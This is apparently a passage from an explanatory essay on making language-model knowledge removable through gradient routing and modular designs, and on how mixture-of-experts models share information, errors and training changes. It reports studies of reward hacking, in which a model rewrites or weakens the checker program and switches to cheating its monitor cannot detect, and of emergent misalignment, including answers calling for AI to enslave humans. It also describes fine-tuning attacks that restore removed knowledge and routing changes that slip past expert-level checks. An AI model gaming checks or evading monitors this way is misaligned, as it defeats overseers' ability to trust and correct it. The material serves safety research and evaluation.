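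In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" train only one of the numbers in the hidden state across most of a model's layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had restricted only "California" in this way.

They also trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially damaged the whole model, raising the prediction error by 1.69 on bioweapons-related texts and 1.94 on ordinary web pages. The researchers repaired it with 32 steps of training on web pages, then tried to restore the virology by training on two documents. The error was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the bioweapons-related texts and 0.03 higher on web pages, so the method had removed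 some virology, but less cleanly than the hospital would want.

### How unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Labeling will always miss some virology text, and a model trained on filtered data will learn from whatever was missed. With gradient routing, much of the knowledge from this unlabeled text still ends up in the removable neurons, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

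A toy case shows why. Suppose the right output for virology texts is 10, and the model adds the outputs of a permanent part and a removable part, which both start at 0. Unlabelled texts train both parts equally, so if all the texts are unlabelled, both parts end up at 5, and deleting the removable part removes half of the knowledge. Now suppose labelled texts have already raised the removable part to 8 and left the permanent part at 0. Unlabelled texts then have an error of only 2 to correct, so the permanent part ends up at 1 and the removable part at 9, and deleting the removable part removes nine tenths of the knowledge.

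Absorption requires the removable part to run on unlabelled text. It doesn't happen in DEMix, the earlier design with one expert for each kind of text, because unlabelled virology text would go to the general expert and train only that expert.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to make Spanish removable but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the permanent weights, compared with 100 per cent for filtering. Leakage was higher in smaller models. The researchers also found that, without any masking, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the removable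 weights.

### Removing biology from an encyclopedia

Shilov and colleagues used a method called selective gradient masking. Text reliably labeled as being about the sensitive subject updated only the removable weights. When training on text reliably labeled as being about other subjects, they switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Text without a reliable label trained the whole model as usual.

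They applied this to a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, treating biology as the sensitive subject. The removable part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. After they deleted it, the model predicted biology articles worse than either of two models trained on filtered data, one without biology and the other also without medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

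On general subjects such as history and geography, the model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computation. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it did only as well as one trained with 38 per cent less. The hospital would notice this loss, because removing biology from the model also weakens its medicine. Filtering only the biology articles out of the training data caused a loss equivalent to 7 per cent of computation on these related subjects, and filtering out the articles on those subjects as well raised it to 67 per cent.

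The ability also has to work while the part is switched on, and here it hardly did. Before the deletion, the model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computation, because so few of its weights could learn from labelled biology texts. When more weights could learn from them, the model matched an ordinary one trained with 30 per cent less computation. Deletion then removed somewhat less of the ability, leaving the model with as much biology as one trained with 88 per cent less computation, compared with 99 per cent less for the stricter version.

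### A core with removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model to work well in both positions. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, came out of a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Each feed-forward block becomes a large core plus one small module for each sensitive subject. The output of the block is

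h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. An operator who wants a model without virology sets the virology module's m to 0 in every layer.

GRAM, the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, has no learned router, although the researchers called it a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts" in a conference abstract. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules run. Afterwards, the operator chooses them. Each module stays on or off for a whole deployment instead of for one token.

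| Text in the batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core only some of the time |
| Unlabelled | The core and all the modules | Everything |

Running a random module with general text trains the core to work whether the modules are on or off. In one experiment without this step, general performance was noticeably worse with a module on than with all of them off.

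The share of virology batches that train the core (attention, the embedding table and all the other common weights) controls how well the model isolates virology. In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the core learned from about half of these batches, although the paper also gives a simplified account in which it learns from none. In a smaller experiment, preventing the core from learning from any sensitive text gave the best removal but also the worst performance on general text and on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep.

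### Reading the results

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, which compares each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data:

compute ratio = s(model) / s(ordinary model)

Here s is the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given prediction error. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps and had an error of 3.2 on virology after 50,000. Another model that finishes training with the same error on virology has a compute ratio of 0.5.

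This doesn't mean the model has lost half of its virology, because error falls slowly late in training. The ordinary model's error might have fallen only from 3.2 to 3.0 in its second 50,000 steps, which would raise the probability it gives the correct token by about 22 per cent on average. A low ratio on a removed subject is good, but the fairest comparison is with a model that never saw the subject, because that model can still predict much of the text from its general knowledge.

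The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, had their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained only on the other 44 topics and four trained on those 44 plus one of the four topics with modules. They also tried adding small adapters for the four topics to a model trained on the other 44, and tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the chosen topics.

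| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within about two hundredths of the filtered models in every column. The ratio for removed topics is high even for the filtered models because stories about aliens are mostly like other children's stories. When Roland and colleagues gave GRAM the start of a story about a boy who wakes to a whirring sound, the version with the alien module continued with a small glowing alien, and the version without it continued with tiny robots working in the fields.

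The last column gives the ratio after the researchers trained each model on 128 stories from each removed topic. The unlearned model recovered almost completely. GRAM and the filtered models recovered less, by about the same amount.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used more realistic subjects and a model with 800 million weights. The model learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, and from about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of these four subjects had a module with 49 million weights.

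GRAM again came close to five filtered models on general text, the subjects it kept and the subjects it removed. Deleting a module mainly raised the error on specialist words. In a sentence about a herpes virus, words such as "latency" and "viral" became harder to predict, while the error on ordinary words hardly changed. The researchers could also turn a module partly on. As they turned it up, the model's performance on that subject rose smoothly, while its general performance stayed the same.

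Training the five filtered models took five times as much computation as training GRAM once. The difference could be larger, because GRAM's modules also worked together. With all four modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though the four had never been on together for labelled text during training. One training run could therefore supply all 16 profiles.

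But adapters on a filtered model, a simpler way to build a switch, matched GRAM in most of this experiment and gave the same fivefold saving. Developers train one model without any of the sensitive subjects and add an adapter for each, so deleting an adapter leaves a base model that was never trained on that subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, because combining adapters made the model worse at every subject. It also did better when the base model's training data was incompletely labelled, because adapters depend on complete labels.

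To test the effect of incomplete labels, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million weights. With all its modules off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, while filtering and adapters each had 0.85. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two. Absorption probably explains this, although the researchers have not tested it directly in GRAM.

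Real labelling errors are rarely random, however. A classifier might miss every virology text written as a forum post, for instance, and the module would have no labelled examples of that kind to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question in their blog post. GRAM also still needs labels for each subject an operator may want to withhold, and someone has to choose those subjects before training starts.

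### Larger models and stronger attackers

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at nearly every size. As size increased, GRAM fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects and recovered less from fine-tuning. The exception was the largest model, which did better on virology than the trend predicted. The researchers attribute this to a change in their training software. They trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

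The trend is encouraging, but it is based on comparing each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A hospital that wanted to keep toxicology from its clerks would care more about what a large model can still explain than about how much worse it is than another large model. All the scores are also based on prediction error, so they don't show whether the models could answer a dangerous question.

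Even the largest of these models has only about 1/560 as many weights as Kimi K3, and it is dense apart from the added modules. Roland and colleagues also do not yet know how the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions, would affect GRAM. Those stages could strengthen or erode the separation.

The attacker in these tests was fairly weak. It fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter model on about half a million tokens per removed subject, or 1.3 per cent of that subject's training text, though it could repeat them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, but the fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of unlearning.

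A more determined attacker could restore the ability by retraining the model. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
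| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original dataset had about 137 million tokens of biology, so recovering the subject took about two thirds as much text. Deleting the right weights can therefore be as secure as never having taught the model biology, but someone who can retrain the model can teach it biology again. The hospital's billing clerks couldn't retrain the model if they could only use it through a website. Anyone who downloaded it could, so developers who publish their weights would at least have to delete the sensitive modules first.

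### Knowledge that does not come in one piece

The hospital's drug checker needs information about which doses are dangerous, and much of it would also help a poisoner. A toxicology module would let the hospital give that information to pharmacists and withhold it from clerks, but it wouldn't separate the good uses from the bad ones. The core also learns some toxicology from general chemistry and medicine. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap this much. Data filtering has the same problem, so a separate service wouldn't solve it either.

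A user can also put the missing knowledge into the conversation. A clerk might paste in a chapter of a toxicology textbook and ask the model to apply it. In the LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' post, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that a developer running a model on its own computers could watch for such material, and that the user would still have to supply a great deal of it. This is reasonable for today's chatbots, but it relies on monitoring as well as the switch, and it doesn't help with a downloaded model.

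Other requests are narrower than a subject. A publisher might want a model to forget one article, and a module for each article would be impractical. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. They assigned each article a random 100 of the 8,000 removable neurons in each layer, and another 500 neurons per layer run for every article. Two articles share only one or two removable neurons per layer on average, so one article's facts can be switched off without losing another's.

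Replacing an article's neurons with those of the most similar article made the model lose most facts found only in the first article, but it kept those that also appeared elsewhere. The resulting model was close to one retrained without that article. The method therefore works well for removing a source but is unsuitable for withholding an ability such as virology, because thousands of articles contribute to it.

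### Switching off a habit

Gradient routing can also work on a finished model, and on behaviour as well as knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score by cheating. The researchers trained a model with eight billion weights on number puzzles for which it had to return both a solution and the program that checked the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the program with one that accepted any solution, or in subtler ways, such as removing the rule that it could use each number only once. The researchers' monitor could detect only the first kind of cheating.

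When the model was penalised for the cheating that the monitor detected, it learned to cheat in other ways, and it removed the rule in about 26 per cent of its answers. Ward and colleagues instead added two adapters and trained only one of them on the flagged answers. They also trained the model on a separate set of programming problems with that adapter switched off, so that it practised working without it. After they deleted the adapter, the model almost never cheated, and the share of puzzles it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before the training.

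Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Its safeguards against dangerous questions still include training models to refuse them and using classifiers to screen the models' inputs and outputs.

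## Do the parts keep information, errors and changes to themselves?

A module that an operator can switch off may still read and affect everything the model does while the module is on. The hospital's billing supplier is more isolated. It receives a patient number, a date and a list of procedures, and if it makes a mistake or retrains its software, the translated letters stay the same. By contrast, an expert receives whatever the model has computed about a token so far, and its output reaches every later layer.

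### One list for everything

An expert reads only the hidden state and, as Herbst and colleagues point out, writes only to it. Every later layer reads the result, so nobody can let one expert use a finding and hide it from the others.

Attention also shares information across the whole text. Suppose a discharge letter begins with the patient's name and a diagnosis of HIV. Forty lines later, the hidden state for "mg" can contain information about both. An expert that handles units doesn't need the diagnosis, but the model has no way to keep it out of the expert's input. A separate dose-conversion service would receive only a number and a unit.

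An expert ignores some of the information it receives. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert computes two lists of 768 numbers from the hidden state. Together these can depend on at most 1,536 of the hidden state's 2,048 independent dimensions, so at least 512 have no effect on that expert. But no designer chose which ones, and nothing ensures that they include diagnoses. Drexler's argument that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have therefore offers little protection inside a network.

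Errors travel by the same route. If an expert's output makes the representation of "5.0 mg" more like that of "50 mg", the next router, attention layer and experts all work from the altered hidden state. Separate services can also pass on errors when one uses another's output, but the hospital can inspect that output and use a simple rule to reject a dose that is ten times too high. The network's layers pass each other only a list of 2,048 numbers, with no labels showing which ones represent the dose.

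### What routing records reveal

Operators can log which experts ran for each token, a record that a dense model doesn't produce. The router's scores might also warn of unusual input. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of web pages, the highest probability that the routers gave to any expert fell. But scrambled text is far stranger than an unusual prescription, so the hospital might not get a warning when it needed one.

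The record of expert choices also contains most of the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token passages using only gpt-oss-20b's choices of experts. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 17.6 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing four experts out of 32 in one layer can carry up to 15.1 bits, and they estimated that the choices for each token carry at most 206 bits over all 24 layers. Even if much of that is repetition or reflects the context, plenty remains to identify the token.

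The experiments covered only short passages and a single model, but the paper's advice that operators protect routing records as carefully as the text itself is still sensible. A hospital that logged routing to monitor its translator would in effect be keeping a second copy of its patients' letters.

Routing records can also help reveal which texts a model learned from. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models on three kinds of text. When OLMoE was fine-tuned on scientific papers, 86.9 per cent of the training texts could be identified from the model's outputs alone, with 1 per cent of other texts wrongly flagged. Adding the routing records raised the share identified to 95.3 per cent. Across all nine combinations of model and kind of text, the gain was between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points.

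The outputs already revealed most of the information, so routing was the smaller leak. But freezing the router during fine-tuning did not reduce the gain from routing, because training on a text changes the hidden states that the router takes as input. Protecting or redesigning the router would therefore not keep this information inside the experts.

### Other people's requests

Attention doesn't reach from one request to another, so separate sessions should keep patients' documents apart. Some mixture-of-experts designs weaken even this separation. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and engineers have often limited how many tokens each expert can take from it:

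limit = C · k · N / n

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts chosen for each token, and C sets how much spare room each expert has. With 96 tokens, eight experts and two experts chosen per token, an even split would give each expert 24 tokens. Setting C to 1.5 raises the limit to 36.

According to *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), an expert that is full does not process any more of the tokens routed to it. If all of a token's chosen experts are full, no expert processes it in that layer. How a token is processed then depends on what other people have sent.

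Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that other requests in the same batch can change a model's answer. They gave Mixtral an artificial limit of 38 tokens per expert and processed the sum "1+1=" together with seven other requests. With certain requests in the batch, the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. It had already been unsure, giving 2 a probability of only 26 per cent and 1 about 20 per cent. When each expert had room for at least half of the batch, the answer stayed the same.

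Models whose experts accept every token the router sends them, such as Mixtral running on its standard software, don't have this problem. In expert choice, where experts pick their tokens, dependence on other requests is part of the design. An overloaded separate translation service might reply late, but it wouldn't translate a letter differently because of another hospital's request.

### A narrow change with broad effects

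Changing one ability can also alter how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known example in February 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it.

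As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so in more than 80 per cent of tests. But it also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour emergent misalignment. On eight such questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

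Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learned from the intentions the answers implied, as well as from the code. The 20 per cent rate comes from questions they selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

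If changes stayed within individual experts, mixture-of-experts models should show less emergent misalignment than dense ones. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* offers some support for this. It compares Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which run a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of their experts for each token, and reports less emergent misalignment in the sparser models. But these three models come from different companies and differ in much more than their routing.

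Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite pattern among larger models. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both mixture-of-experts models, were clearly more misaligned in both runs. On a ten-point scale, insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score by 3.1 points in one run and 4.4 in the other. Qwen3-235B runs eight of its 128 experts per layer, as Qwen3-30B-A3B does, so sparse routing alone did not protect it.

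Schreiber and Goldstein think size matters more, since these were the only two instruction-trained open models they tested with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size among eight models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They trained each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with

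Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r and r′ are the rates of the behaviour before and after training. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives a Δ of 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Both studies trained the models through low-rank adapters, so all the new weights were in a small part that anyone could delete. While that part was on, however, it affected answers on many subjects. A module that stays off during other jobs, as GRAM's can, would not affect those jobs. But if a hospital left its billing adapter on while translating letters, the adapter could affect the translations.

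The layers that all tokens share may help the change spread. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) by their contribution to misalignment in several versions of a small Qwen model. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version, although the versions were trained on different harmful examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training shifts the hidden states of training prompts and unrelated questions in partly overlapping directions.

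Harmful behaviour spreads broadly but unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 test questions were from the training examples in the original model's hidden states. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. After retraining its model, a hospital could use such distances to decide which jobs to retest first. It couldn't safely skip the distant ones, because a correlation of this strength leaves many exceptions.

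The effect is also fragile. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

Stopping training early may also help, though the evidence is mixed. Betley and colleagues doubted it would, because the way misalignment and skill at the task developed did not suggest a safe point to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment from insecure code in seven cases, and in five of them an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task without becoming misaligned. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none had an earlier version that had learned that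 much while staying aligned. Some of the test questions were about human safety, so training on harmful medical advice was bound to affect the score more directly than training on insecure code.

The hospital's new billing codes would be accurate, unlike the training data in these experiments, so an ordinary update is much less likely to make the translator produce hostile output. The safety officer would still have to repeat the translation tests.

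### Experts as checks on one another

Experts that train together can learn errors that cancel out, so correcting one expert can make the whole model worse. For example, if the right answer is 10 and two experts output 12 and 8, their average is correct. If an engineer corrected only the 12, the average would fall to 9.

Conversely, approving every expert isn't enough to approve the model. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes an experiment on OLMoE that retrained only the routers and left the experts unchanged. The model then behaved differently on certain inputs but kept its accuracy on ordinary ones. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed in *RASA* that safety training can also reduce harmful answers by changing which experts run, without repairing the experts responsible for those answers.

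One expert can't give a useful second opinion on another either, because it outputs a list of numbers for later layers rather than a judgement about a dose. Neurons in experts are often easier to interpret than those in dense models, which may help people inspect an expert, but the independent opinion then comes from those people.

The hospital could instead ask the whole model to check its own translation. The same weights would then produce both the letter and the check, so their errors would probably coincide more often than chance. Even a weak connection matters. If two systems have error rates p and q, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is

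P = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Take the earlier error rates of one in 1,000 for the translator and one in 100 for the checker, and apply the checker's rate to all letters. Raising ρ from zero to only 0.1 then raises the rate of undetected wrong doses from one letter in 100,000 to about one in 3,100.

Separate services built from one base model have the same weakness, and one service can pick up another's faults through training data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. If a drug checker were trained on text written by the translator's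 model, reading that text might not reveal the faults they shared.

With separate services, the hospital can at least choose a drug checker that another developer trained on different data. The experts in an ordinary model all come from one training run. Even the experts that different owners train for FlexOlmo start as copies of the same public model.
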